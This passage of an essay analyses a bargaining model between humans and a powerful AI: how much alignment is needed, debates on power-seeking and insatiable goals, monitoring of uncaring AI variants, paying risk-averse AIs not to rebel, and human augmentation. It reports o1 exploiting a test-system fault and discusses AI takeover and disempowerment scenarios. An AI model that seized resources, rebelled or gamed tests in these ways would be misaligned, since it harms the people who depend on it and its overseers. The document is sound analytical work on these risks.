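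As with the three investment projects in the previous section, a safer fallback becomes the best choice as the AI's bargaining weight rises. When p is close to 1, if people become twice as productive, the AI halves their share of resources, from 3.8% to 1.9%, and they are no better off.

The minimum share creates an exception. Suppose the AI has to give up 5% of the resources to keep people working. At s = 10, this share gives people 62% of their old payoff. At s = 20, it gives them their full old payoff, however strong a bargainer the AI is. Productivity would then protect people as long as the AI needed their work enough to give up the 5%.

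The table also treats each change as separate, which is too generous in some cases. A threat that would harm people if they carried it out raises δ along with γ. A higher s doesn't improve the fallback in this model, because the fallback is a fraction of what people had before AI. A skill that people could keep using alone should therefore count partly as a reduction in δ.

### Care in place of leverage

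Once θ = 1 and γ = 0, an uncaring AI loses output on every unit of resources it leaves to people and gains nothing in return. An AI will then leave people at or above their baseline only if it values their welfare. Mohseni represents this concern with alignment α. The AI gives weight α to the human payoff and the remaining 1 − α to its own goal.

Leaving people the share 1/s costs the AI κ/s of goal output and gives people a payoff of 0.63. The AI prefers this to keeping everything only if 0.63α is more than (1 − α)κ/s. The alignment required is therefore at least

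κ / (κ + 0.63s)

With s = 10, this bound is 0.94 for an AI with κ = 100 and 0.994 for one with κ = 1,000. It holds for any method of dividing the gains, because it assumes only that each side does better than it would without the other. The particular numbers mean little, since they depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs, but in any fixed units the bound approaches 1 as κ grows and s stays the same.

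Competition can also favour AIs that don't care about people. An AI that leaves resources to people keeps less for itself, so uncaring variants will spread faster if variants spread in proportion to what they keep and nothing penalises those that keep everything. To prevent this in Mohseni's model, the expected penalty must be at least as large as the share that caring variants give away. If caring variants give away 10% of their resources and uncaring variants lose half of theirs when caught, monitors must catch at least a fifth of the uncaring variants.

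### Are the AI's goals insatiable?

The demand for near-perfect alignment rests on the premise that AI goals are insatiable, meaning that as capability grows, the value the AI gets from one more unit of resources rises without limit relative to the value people at their baseline would get from it. In the sweep, about 42% of points required an alignment of 0.9 or more when the value of the AI's output grew with its capability, compared with none when it did not grow.

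In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky defends the premise that a superintelligence would want unlimited resources. He argues that companies want AI that solves hard problems, and that training on hard problems rewards persistence. In one security test he cites, OpenAI's o1 model found that its target had failed to start, and got the answer by exploiting a fault in the test system. He also argues that a company that built an AI content with a solar panel in the woods would count it as a failure and build another, and that even a lazy AI might create a successor that isn't lazy. But o1 was persisting at a task people had set, and an AI could be relentless about finishing a task without wanting unlimited resources afterwards.

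Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the premise's defenders are too quick to infer that an agent would pursue something because it would be useful. Money would help most people reach their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI would seek power even if that meant ruining humanity.

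Mohseni supports part of the premise with a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. It shows that under most ways of assigning rewards to possible states of the world, an agent does best by keeping more options open, so it tends to avoid shutdown, a single state it cannot leave. Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. The same reasoning implies that most agents would choose Dreamland, because it offers so many options. If they really would, designers have an easy way to keep AI harmless. But if a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, the number of options is weak evidence of how it will behave.

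These objections leave the premise unproven but don't refute it. Mohseni's argument also doesn't require the catastrophe that Thorstad doubts, since an AI could leave people worse off just by outbidding them for resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but that it may not predict much unless one already knows what the agent wants. The idea predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and a far more capable AI might be such an agent.

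Developers may also be able to choose how an AI values additional resources. An AI with steeply diminishing returns to resources would soon have most of what it wanted. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Thornley and MacAskill, argues that people could pay such an AI to cooperate instead of rebelling, perhaps for as little as 10 cents a day, even if its goals were otherwise misaligned. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that training on a written description of the desired character can make AI agents more risk-averse. The training aims for an agent that prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100, but prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a certain $5. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* advises developers to satisfy unintended preferences when doing so is safe and takes few resources, since refusing can needlessly turn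 an AI into an adversary.

The small payment works because rebellion is a gamble. A cautious AI accepts a guaranteed 10 cents because it might lose everything by fighting. An AI that was certain to win would face no such risk, and by then people might have nothing to offer it that it couldn't take. The AI's risk aversion would still help people in bargaining, because the more risk-averse side tends to get the smaller share. It would also reduce how aligned the AI needs to be, because a satisfied AI gives up little of value when it leaves people a tenth of the resources. But the AI would still need to care about people to some degree, since a wholly uncaring AI with θ = 1 and γ = 0 has no reason to give up even that little.

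### Would people be cheap to keep?

Growth might make human needs a trivial share of total output. According to MIRI, Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. If people needed only that share, the condition for a good deal would hold even for an AI that depended on them for a billionth of its output. The alignment required would also stop rising if human productivity (s) rose as fast as AI capability (κ). If κ were always ten times s, the bound would stay at 0.94.

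However, an AI doesn't have a motive to meet a demand just because the demand is small. Yudkowsky compares Earth's sunlight to $77 of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. A very strong bargainer would also give people no more than they could get without a deal, however little they needed, unless it had to offer more to keep them working.

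There may also be a limit to how few resources people can live on. Mohseni points out that technology can reduce the land, food and energy they need only so far. The formula 1/s has no such limit, because it assumes that a large enough rise in productivity can make up for any loss of resources. The sweep also covers payoffs in which productivity makes up for lost resources less well. At the extreme, higher productivity doesn't help people at all, and they need 63% of all resources to match their old position. The shape of the human payoff affected the alignment required almost as much as the AI's independence did.

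### An AI that leaves people alone

If δ were zero, the AI would take nothing from people when talks failed, so they would need neither leverage nor the AI's care. A small δ would also help, since at δ = 0.05 even an AI with nearly all the bargaining weight could push people only 5% below their old position.

In the discussion beneath *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Barnett argues for a low δ by comparing future humans to today's hunter-gatherers. Hunter-gatherers rarely get in the way of other people's plans, so hardly anyone has a reason to fight them. Barnett accepts that people might raise wild animals as a counterexample, since builders who clear a forest kill the animals there without ill will, but doubts that AI would treat humans that way.

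A commenter in the same discussion objects that a negotiated peace can amount to extortion. As AI systems stood to lose less from a war and people had less to offer, people would accept steadily worse terms to avoid one. Barnett replies that such deals would still leave people better off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much new wealth.

Mohseni's model supports the commenter on this point. New wealth increases what the two sides can divide, but bargaining guarantees people only their fallback. Barnett's conclusion would follow if δ were near zero, the AI bargained weakly enough, or it cared enough about people, but economic growth alone ensures none of these conditions. The hunter-gatherer comparison is also less comforting once we consider land, because posing no threat protects a group from people who would fear it but not from people who want its land.

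### Does AI power come at human expense?

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, examines the step from AI gaining power to humans losing it, which many arguments about AI leave out. Power can mean the capacity to do things or the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. If an AI gains illegitimate power over people, they lose power by definition. But both sides can gain capacity, as when a researcher who cures cancer becomes richer and more capable and patients become more capable too. The usual reasons for expecting AI to seek power concern the capacity to do things, so they do not show that people would lose power.

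People could lose if an AI sought control over them, either to use their labor or to stop them from interfering. Bales notes that this requires AI in a "Goldilocks zone", strong enough to control people but not so strong that their labor is useless and their resistance harmless. In Mohseni's terms, θ must be below 1 or γ above 0. The same conditions give people the leverage to demand a share, so that leverage could also give an AI a reason to subdue them. The AI might still choose trade over force, because people could retaliate, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and trade might bring it the same benefits at less risk.

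People outside the Goldilocks zone, who were neither useful nor dangerous to the AI, could also lose because it took resources they needed. According to Bales, this is most likely if the AI has goals that cover long periods and large scales, and for which more is always better. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably and considers the case for radical disempowerment speculative, but agrees that the case is relatively strong if the AI is capable enough and has such goals.

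Part of the conflict in Mohseni's model comes from the assumption that the two sides divide a fixed unit of resources, so whatever one side gets is unavailable to the other. In the model, growth can make resources more productive but can't add new ones. But a new mining technology, in Bales's example, can leave both its inventor and everyone else with more. If AI mostly opened up resources that people could never reach before, it could become far richer without pushing people below their baseline.

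Keeping the baseline might not be enough. Bales imagines a future in which people keep most of Earth's resources while AI takes the rest of the Milky Way. People could live well, but they would have no say in most of what civilization became. Measuring their payoff only by consumption leaves out that loss.

Mohseni therefore extends the model to people who also value being able to correct the AI and would not accept any amount of consumption in exchange for losing that ability entirely. Let c be the weight they give to control and ρ (rho) the chance that they would use full control to correct the AI. If the AI has almost all the bargaining weight and has fully achieved a bounded goal, people stay above their baseline only if its alignment is at least ρ/(ρ + c). With c = 0.25, this threshold is 0.5 when ρ = 0.25 and 0.75 when ρ = 0.75. It rises with ρ because the AI gives up more by letting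 people keep control when they are more likely to correct it. The threshold doesn't depend on insatiable goals or grow with capability.

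## How much smarter could people make themselves, and how soon?

In Mohseni's model, people do better if they use resources more productively, lose less when bargaining fails or bargain more skilfully. Augmentation, the part of adaptation that raises what individual people can do, might help with all three. Nobody knows how much an extra IQ point would change any of them. The size and timing of possible gains in intelligence are easier to estimate. A gain helps in a negotiation only once the technology works and the people who benefit are old enough to act, which adds about twenty years for anything done to an embryo.

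### Choosing among embryos

During in vitro fertilization (IVF), doctors often create several embryos and transfer one at a time. A laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read their DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Parents who want a more intelligent child can choose to transfer the embryo with the highest score for intelligence first. The procedure doesn't change the DNA, so the whole gain comes from choosing among the embryos.

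Suppose a couple has five embryos with predicted IQs of 95, 98, 100, 103 and 104. A random pick would have a predicted IQ of 100 on average, so choosing the best one gains 4 points. The gain grows if the predictions are further apart or if there are more embryos to choose from. On average it is

gain = m × 15 × √(R²/2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of its spread in the population. R² is the fraction of the variance in IQ that the score explains, and m is the number of standard deviations by which the best of the group tends to exceed the average. The value of m is about 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The 2 appears because the genetic variance among siblings is half of that in the population, according to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*.

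R² has to be measured within families. A score may predict well among strangers partly because people with high scores tend to grow up in more favorable homes. Siblings share a home, so if a score still predicts which of them will do better, that prediction reflects the effects of their own genes. Only that part of the score's predictive power helps parents choose among their own embryos.

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known early estimates of IQ gains from embryo selection in 2014. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports that they assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos and found that choosing the best of ten would gain an average of 11.5 points over a random choice. Their assumption requires a genetic score that explains half of all IQ differences, far more than any score explained at the time. Gwern calculated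 in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* that selecting from ten embryos with the best score of 2016 would gain about 3 points. A perfect score based on common variants would explain at least 33% of differences and gain about 9 points.

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the maximum gain lower. It uses a large 2022 study of siblings, which implies that even an ideal polygenic score of this type would explain only 14% of IQ differences, and that using it to choose among ten embryos would gain only 6 IQ points. For comparison, one person's results on two IQ tests taken 30 days apart differ by 8 points on average.

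Companies now report higher figures. *How to Make Superbabies* puts the gain from an earlier service, Heliospect's, at 3 to 7 IQ points, depending mostly on the number of embryos. In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics described a model that explained about 19% of cognitive variation when tested on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports a predicted difference of 14.3 points between the best and worst of ten embryos. The expected gain from choosing the best embryo is only about half of that, 7.2 points, because without the test parents would on average get an average embryo, not the worst one.

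The table applies the formula to each of these figures.

| IQ differences explained | Basis | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | Earlier score for IQ | 2.7 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| 14% | Ceiling from the 2022 sibling study | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 19% | Nucleus, 2026 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| 33% | Ceiling from 2016 genetic data | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 50% | Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

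Nucleus's 19% is already above the supposed ceiling of 14%. Part of the disagreement may come from the use of short tests, which measure intelligence imprecisely and so understate what genes contribute. Gwern estimates that the 33% would rise above 44% with better testing.

All of these gains are calculated, since nobody has followed selected children to adulthood. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, a body through which American advertisers regulate themselves, concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify the embryo that would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. According to Radar Digital, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine considers polygenic screening too poorly supported to offer to patients. There is no agreed standard for how accurate the science must be before clinics use it, according to Live Science (2026).

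Real gains would also be smaller because couples rarely have ten healthy embryos, and the best one may die in storage or fail to implant. When Gwern modelled these losses for two groups of IVF patients, using the scores available in 2016, the expected gain fell to between 0.4 and 0.7 points. Extra embryos soon add little, and doubling the gain from ten embryos takes about a thousand.

Gwern doubts that more than about a tenth of Americans would ever use IVF for this purpose. If a tenth of births gained 7 points each, that generation's average would rise by only 0.7 points. The effect would be greater at the top of the range. A selected child would be roughly three times as likely as others to score above 145, so the generation would have about a quarter more people at that level. That might noticeably increase the supply of exceptional scientists, but not before the late 2040s.

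Higher intelligence from embryo selection is a general investment, because people would keep it if AI systems stopped cooperating. It would probably make them more productive both with AI and without it. If those two gains were equal, people would receive the full value of the improvement, regardless of the AI's bargaining power. The weaknesses of embryo selection are therefore that its gains are small and slow to arrive.

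### Larger genetic changes

Embryo selection would become much more powerful if laboratories could turn ordinary cells into eggs and sperm. A couple could then choose among hundreds of embryos, which Gwern thinks might raise a trait by one or two standard deviations, or 15 to 30 points in the case of IQ. Eventually, testing another embryo would cost more than the expected gain from it.

Iterated embryo selection goes further by breeding several generations in the laboratory. Technicians would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and pick again. Shulman and Bostrom suggested that each round might take six months or less, compared with more than twenty years for a human generation. The wiki article *Iterated embryo selection* says that the method could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations, and that the main technical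 obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells.

Even without that obstacle, ten rounds could take five years, and the first children would need another twenty to grow up. Gwern expected the technology itself to take more than ten years from 2016 or 2017, and possibly decades, and guessed that the first optimized embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million. Laboratories could spread that cost over many children, but the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them, which would deter some people. To avoid inbreeding, laboratories would also need many donors or would have to use some of each round's selection to remove harmful variants.

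Editing could in principle avoid repeated selection by changing an embryo's DNA directly. But it requires knowing which variants cause differences in intelligence, while a polygenic score can make predictions from variants that merely tend to be inherited with them. Each causal variant adds very little. If a typical edit added a tenth of a point, a gain of 10 points would take a hundred successful edits, and each edit risks damaging the DNA elsewhere. Gwern judged that the methods of 2016 and 2017 could make only a few different edits at once. Building a whole genome from scratch would remove this limit, but Gwern estimated that it was more than 15 years away and would cost about $1 billion.

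Editing the genes of adults would be far more useful in a negotiation that might happen soon, because there would be no need to wait for children to grow up. But a commenter on *We have to Upgrade*, an online essay from early 2023, points out that many genes affect intelligence by shaping the brain early in life, so changing them in an adult would be too late. Another commenter describes using ultrasound to help genes pass from the blood into the brain, which would solve the problem of delivery but not the problem of timing.

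MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) suggested that iterated selection might be the only form of intelligence amplification, apart from copying brains into computers, strong enough to change AI risk substantially. Like ordinary embryo selection, iterated selection would give people abilities they could keep without AI. But if a fallback depended on later generations being equally capable, people would also need to run the laboratories themselves.

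### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, or sends signals into it, often through implanted electrodes. Adults could use one, so any gains would not have to wait for a new generation to grow up. Such devices already let some paralysed people type and move a cursor, but it is less clear that they can make a healthy person more capable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain why brain implants would struggle to improve on ordinary devices in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A screen already delivers information to the brain quickly, because the visual system is good at absorbing words. To beat reading, an implant would have to connect new knowledge to a person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists don't know how the brain stores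 these. Implants would also struggle to beat keyboards, mice and steering wheels at getting instructions out of the brain.

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behavior conveys only about 10 bits of information per second. A typist who presses ten keys a second produces about 10 bits per second, because each letter of English text is so predictable from the letters before it that it carries only about one bit. An interface that restored this speed to someone who cannot move would change their life. But if the limit is how fast people think and decide, a connection that carried 1,000 bits per second would not let a healthy person make decisions a hundred times as fast. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* also says the bottleneck seems to be the speed of human thought rather than the bandwidth of communication.

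*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) compares brain-machine interfaces with brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Kitamura imagines attaching large amounts of this tissue to a person's brain. He or she assumes that any thinking that determines whether someone has truly consented must happen in that person's own brain. An external machine can do any amount of other work, but a person can exchange only as much information with it as the brain can handle. Interfaces therefore leave a fixed limit on the decisions people can make for themselves, while added tissue would raise that limit because it counts as part of the brain.

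In Kitamura's scenario, AI capability grows exponentially. People need no help at first, then can use either interfaces or added brain tissue, and finally need added tissue, alone or combined with interfaces, because interfaces alone have reached their limit. Kitamura prefers the combination, assuming that the risk to a person's identity rises with the amount of added tissue.

The model is consistent, but it contains no data, and its conclusions follow closely from its assumptions. Someone who thinks a well-integrated chip could be as much a part of a person's mind as new tissue would reject the distinction between the two methods. The model also allows unlimited growth in brain tissue but leaves out how fast people could add it. Suppose an AI has the capacity of one human brain today and doubles every year. After ten years it would match 1,024 brains, so a person who relied on tissue alone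 would need the equivalent of 1,023 extra brains to keep up. Kitamura acknowledges that the speed of augmentation is a question for later work.

A brain interface that decodes signals on its own chip, and that human technicians can repair, is a general investment because it could keep working after a break with AI. One that relies on an AI to interpret the signals is relationship-specific, so its users would face the hold-up problem and could lose part of their ability to think. An AI that could write to people's brains might also influence what they were willing to accept. The same commenter warns against giving such access to an AI that people don't trust.

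Interfaces might help with bargaining in another way. The commenter suggests that American and Chinese leaders could use them to prove they were telling the truth about an AI treaty. Reliable mind-reading would let others inspect people's intentions, somewhat as inspecting AI systems may help those systems make commitments. But it would show only what a leader intended at the time, and leaders can change their minds.

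### Whole-brain emulation

Whole-brain emulation would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. If it worked, the emulated person would start out no smarter than the original, but could run faster and be copied. At a hundred times normal speed, an emulation would do a year's thinking in less than four days. A thousand copies of a good engineer could work on a thousand problems. Emulation is the only route that could grow as AI does, because adding computing hardware would allow more speed and more copies.

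Emulation also seems the furthest away. *We have to Upgrade* guesses that people could upgrade their minds through interfaces in about 15 years, with very wide error bars, and expects emulation to take longer. The commenter quoted above thinks advanced AI could develop emulation quickly. In that case, though, people would get it only after the negotiation had begun, and perhaps only if the AI was willing to help.

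Research towards emulation could also strengthen AI. Scientists would probably understand some of the brain's methods before they could copy a whole person, and AI developers could use those methods first. Yudkowsky and Soares worry similarly that work on interfaces might reveal enough about how the brain stores thoughts to inspire AI researchers before biologists could finish. People would then lose part of the advantage they gained from the research.

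Emulated people would keep their abilities after a break with AI only if they kept their hardware. They would need chips, electricity and cooling, and whoever controlled these could pause or delete them. For an emulation on a computer controlled by the AI, δ might be close to 1, because the emulation could lose everything if bargaining failed. On secure computers powered and repaired by people, emulation could be an excellent general investment. Emulation would also make people compete with AI more directly, since both would want the same equipment.

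### Can augmented people keep pace?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that augmented humans have no realistic chance of keeping up with unrestrained AI. They compare augmentation to trying in 1908 to build cyborg horses that could race the Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible, but engineers would have built the car long before the horse, even if they had started on the horse twenty years earlier. Augmentation has to work with an evolved brain, while AI developers can change almost anything about their systems. If an implant let someone control ten computers at once, an AI might control a million while working ten thousand times faster.

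The delays support this argument. *We have to Upgrade* allowed 15 years for an upgrade, but only about six before people lost control of AI. Some commenters thought even 15 years was too hopeful. One saw almost no chance of an upgrade in that time, because nobody yet knows how to raise average intelligence significantly and testing alone might take 15 years. Another, who had left a doctorate in neuroscience to work on AI, expected substantial enhancement in 50 to 75 years. A third thought the enhancements on offer would let people keep up with AI for at most a few weeks or months, because AI would keep improving while their brains stayed much the same.

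However, people don't need to be as capable as the AI to get a good bargain, since the AI's capability cancels out of Mohseni's condition for a mutually good deal when threats are set aside. Augmentation could therefore help even if the gap kept growing, for example by producing the engineers who make hospitals and power grids work without AI. The horse argument defeats the hope of outpacing AI, but not the smaller aim of being able to manage without it. Delay threatens that aim, because a better fallback in 2050 doesn't help in a negotiation in 2035.

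Yudkowsky and Soares favor augmentation if governments first stop AI development. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they argue that people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann might be able to work out how to align a superintelligence, meaning give it goals that people would endorse. Today's researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that only looks right. People with better judgment might notice their own mistakes before an experiment exposed them, which matters if the first failure could be fatal. The plan would need many such researchers and years or decades of work, so Yudkowsky and Soares do not think it can run alongside an AI race. They have spoken to biotechnology researchers who see promising approaches, but they themselves remain very unsure that the plan would work.

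A halt would also remove the main objection to the slow genetic routes. A 25-year pause would give children from today's embryo selection time to begin their careers, and it might allow a first generation from iterated selection if that technology arrived very early. But a gain of 7 points would not bring a typical researcher anywhere near von Neumann's level, so the plan depends on methods that don't yet exist.

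Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, argues more broadly that human intelligence amplification lowers the risk of extinction from AI. He starts with a reversal test. Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would reduce the risk, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the best one, so higher intelligence probably helps. He also expects that having more scientists who can cure diseases and create wealth would weaken the case for building dangerous AI to do the same. Finally, he thinks good outcomes need more understanding than bad ones, because there are far fewer ways to build a safe AI than a harmful one.

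One objection is that some of the extra geniuses would build AI. MIRI considered this in 2013 and could not tell whether iterated selection would help or hurt. Smarter people might be wiser, but they might also speed up general AI research more than safety research, which is harder to split among many people. Benson-Tilsen replies that smarter AI researchers would see the danger sooner, and that others would find it harder to dismiss warnings from people plainly more able than themselves. He acknowledges that even very intelligent people can deceive themselves.

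The reversal test is weaker here than it looks, because greater intelligence might raise the risk from AI at some levels and lower it at others. If solving alignment requires people well beyond von Neumann, as Yudkowsky and Soares suspect, a modest rise in ability could speed up AI without making it safe, while a larger rise could also make it safe. Benson-Tilsen doesn't present the test as a proof. An embryo chosen today will not become a researcher for more than twenty years, so the hope that smarter people will make AI safe and the worry that they will speed it up both matter mainly if the world slows AI development well below its present speed.

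### Would augmented people bargain for everyone else?

Suppose a few people do become much more capable and negotiate with AI on behalf of humanity. In the earlier example, negotiators skilled enough to lower p from 0.9 to 0.5 would raise the human share from 23 to 35. But if the negotiators were 1% of the population and everyone shared equally, they would receive only 0.12 of the extra 12. The AI would lose 12, so it could offer them far more than 0.12 to bargain less hard. They would accept unless they cared about other people or feared punishment.

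Yudkowsky and Soares think such problems are manageable for modest enhancement. Augmented people would have the same kind of brain and much the same emotions as everyone else, unlike an AI trained to sound human. They recommend choosing people who are visibly altruistic, raising their intelligence slowly and giving them well-designed institutions to work in. They accept that worrying about a power grab is reasonable. Human motives also don't guarantee loyalty, since ordinary negotiators sometimes take bribes.

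Much therefore depends on who gets access. Benson-Tilsen argues that majorities usually restrain people who break shared moral rules, and that a technology available only to a minority can help that minority escape restraint, so he expects amplification to be safer if it is widely available. The early market gives some reason for concern. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* describes tests now on sale that include predictions of intelligence, and D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, writes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't. A gain of a few IQ points per child is unlikely to create a separate class of negotiators. Iterated selection could, because it might produce a small group of children far more capable than their contemporaries and more closely related to one another than to the parents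 who raised them.

More radical changes could give people different interests as well as different abilities. An emulated person has no use for farmland or clean water but needs a great deal of electricity. A deal that gave the AI most of the land and left the emulations their data centers might suit both and ruin everyone else. Emulations could also copy themselves until they outnumbered biological people, and then claim most of the human share even if negotiators divided it equally per person. One commenter on *We have to Upgrade* expects that if people were closely joined to AI systems, the machine part would keep improving until the combination was basically an AI. The combination's fallback would then count towards d_A instead of d_H.

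Emulations and augmented people would have a reason to stay loyal to the rest of humanity if they depended on it. Emulations would lose by betraying biological people if they needed those people to guard and repair their computers. Augmented negotiators would also lose by betraying the people they represented if they had to live among them. These reasons would weaken if the AI could offer the same protection and repairs, so unaugmented people would need to keep some power over both their representatives and the AI.

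## Does working with AI tools strengthen the human side?

Genetic enhancement would take decades to help, but people can use AI tools now. An engineer or negotiator with a capable model can already do things they couldn't do alone, and they can do more whenever the model improves. If that continued, people might keep pace with AI by using it.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best-known case for this view. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society over decades, with people and organisations in control throughout.

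### Why people with tools might keep up

Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), attributes human ability more to the mastery of tools than to biology. People on the prehistoric savanna had much the same brains as modern forecasters, but they could not have forecast an election because they lacked polls, statistics and training.

If ability comes from tools, and AI is a tool, then better AI makes people more able. The right test therefore compares AI working alone with people who use AI, rather than with unaided people. Progress in AI can raise the performance of both AI alone and the people who use it.

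People could still fall behind if computing power gave machines a decisive lead, as it does in chess. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that most tasks aren't like chess. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk distinguish the computational limit on human performance in chess from two other limits. Some tasks, such as writing, have an intrinsic limit, presumably because a good essay can get only so much better. Others, such as medical research, depend on knowledge nobody has yet, and a faster thinker still has to wait for the results of a trial.

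The last step is to distinguish capability from power. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* identifies this as the main disagreement, because people who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable system will be more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI affects the world only when someone deploys it, and that laws, institutions and restricted access can limit it from outside. They think people can control AI without first aligning its goals, and that doing so isn't especially hard.

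*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay from 2026, objects that treating people and their AI as one unit credits every improvement in AI to people by definition. Its example is "centaur" chess, in which a human and a computer play as a team. Garry Kasparov argued for years that such teams could beat the strongest computer alone, but by about 2013 the human had become useless. The definition becomes a problem only when the person contributes nothing, because "people using AI" then perform exactly as well as AI alone, and the AI has no reason to pay for their help.

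In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan defends the framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. The 2025 guide argued more confidently that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove bottlenecks outside the system.

### The forecasting prediction

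Narayanan and Kapoor made a testable prediction that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple software. They believed that such teams already come close to the irreducible error, the part of the future that nobody could predict from the available information. Forecasting matters in bargaining because a negotiator has to judge what the other side will accept and whether it will carry out a threat.

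The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in the summer. The summer gap is a statistical tie (p = 0.935), meaning that if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots, rather than the best ten, trailed by 12 points.

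The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest open to people and machines. On August 20, a bot was in first place, people were second and third, and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). When the contest ended in September, AI systems held the top two places, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes a similar result on a separate benchmark, which compares AI with a group of people who have an exceptional forecasting record.

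The prediction has narrowly held so far. One cup is a small sample, and a tie could mean either that both sides are near the limit of what anyone can predict, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or that AI is passing the human level as it improves. The next few seasons should help show which, because scores would level off at a real limit. The size of the gap will also depend on the questions. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* points out that sports leagues deliberately make results hard to predict, using salary caps and draft systems to even out the teams, so a much better forecaster might gain only a small edge there. Wars and elections are not evened out in this way, so they may leave more room to improve on the best human forecasters.

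Even a permanent tie in forecasting would only partly support the argument. People could predict the AI's next move almost as well as the AI could, which would help keep its bargaining weight p down. But an AI that forecasts as well as ten professionals doesn't need them, so the tie would not make it more dependent on people.

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the cases where the two weren't equally persuasive. Participants had nothing to lose by conceding, so the result doesn't refute the prediction, but it is a bad sign for negotiators who plan to talk directly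 to a far more capable model.

### What a person adds to a strong AI

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments, published from 2020 to mid-2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

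The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. This is probably because people who know a task better than the AI can tell when to overrule it, while people who know it less well also overrule good answers. Combinations did better at creating text, images and other content than at making decisions. Most of the AI systems in these experiments were far weaker than today's.

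Newer experiments show how much AI can help people. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) gave product development problems to 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. Individuals with AI produced solutions 0.37 standard deviations better than individuals without it, while working with a human colleague instead of AI improved solutions by 0.24. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, a study of 991 forecasters, Schoenegger and colleagues found that a strong AI assistant improved accuracy by 24 to 28% compared with a control group that had a weaker model. Both studies compare people who have good AI with people who don't, so neither result shows how well the AI would have done alone.

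When researchers also test the AI alone, it often does better than people using it. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than a control group using whatever sources they normally would. Some left out important symptoms, and others overlooked correct suggestions.

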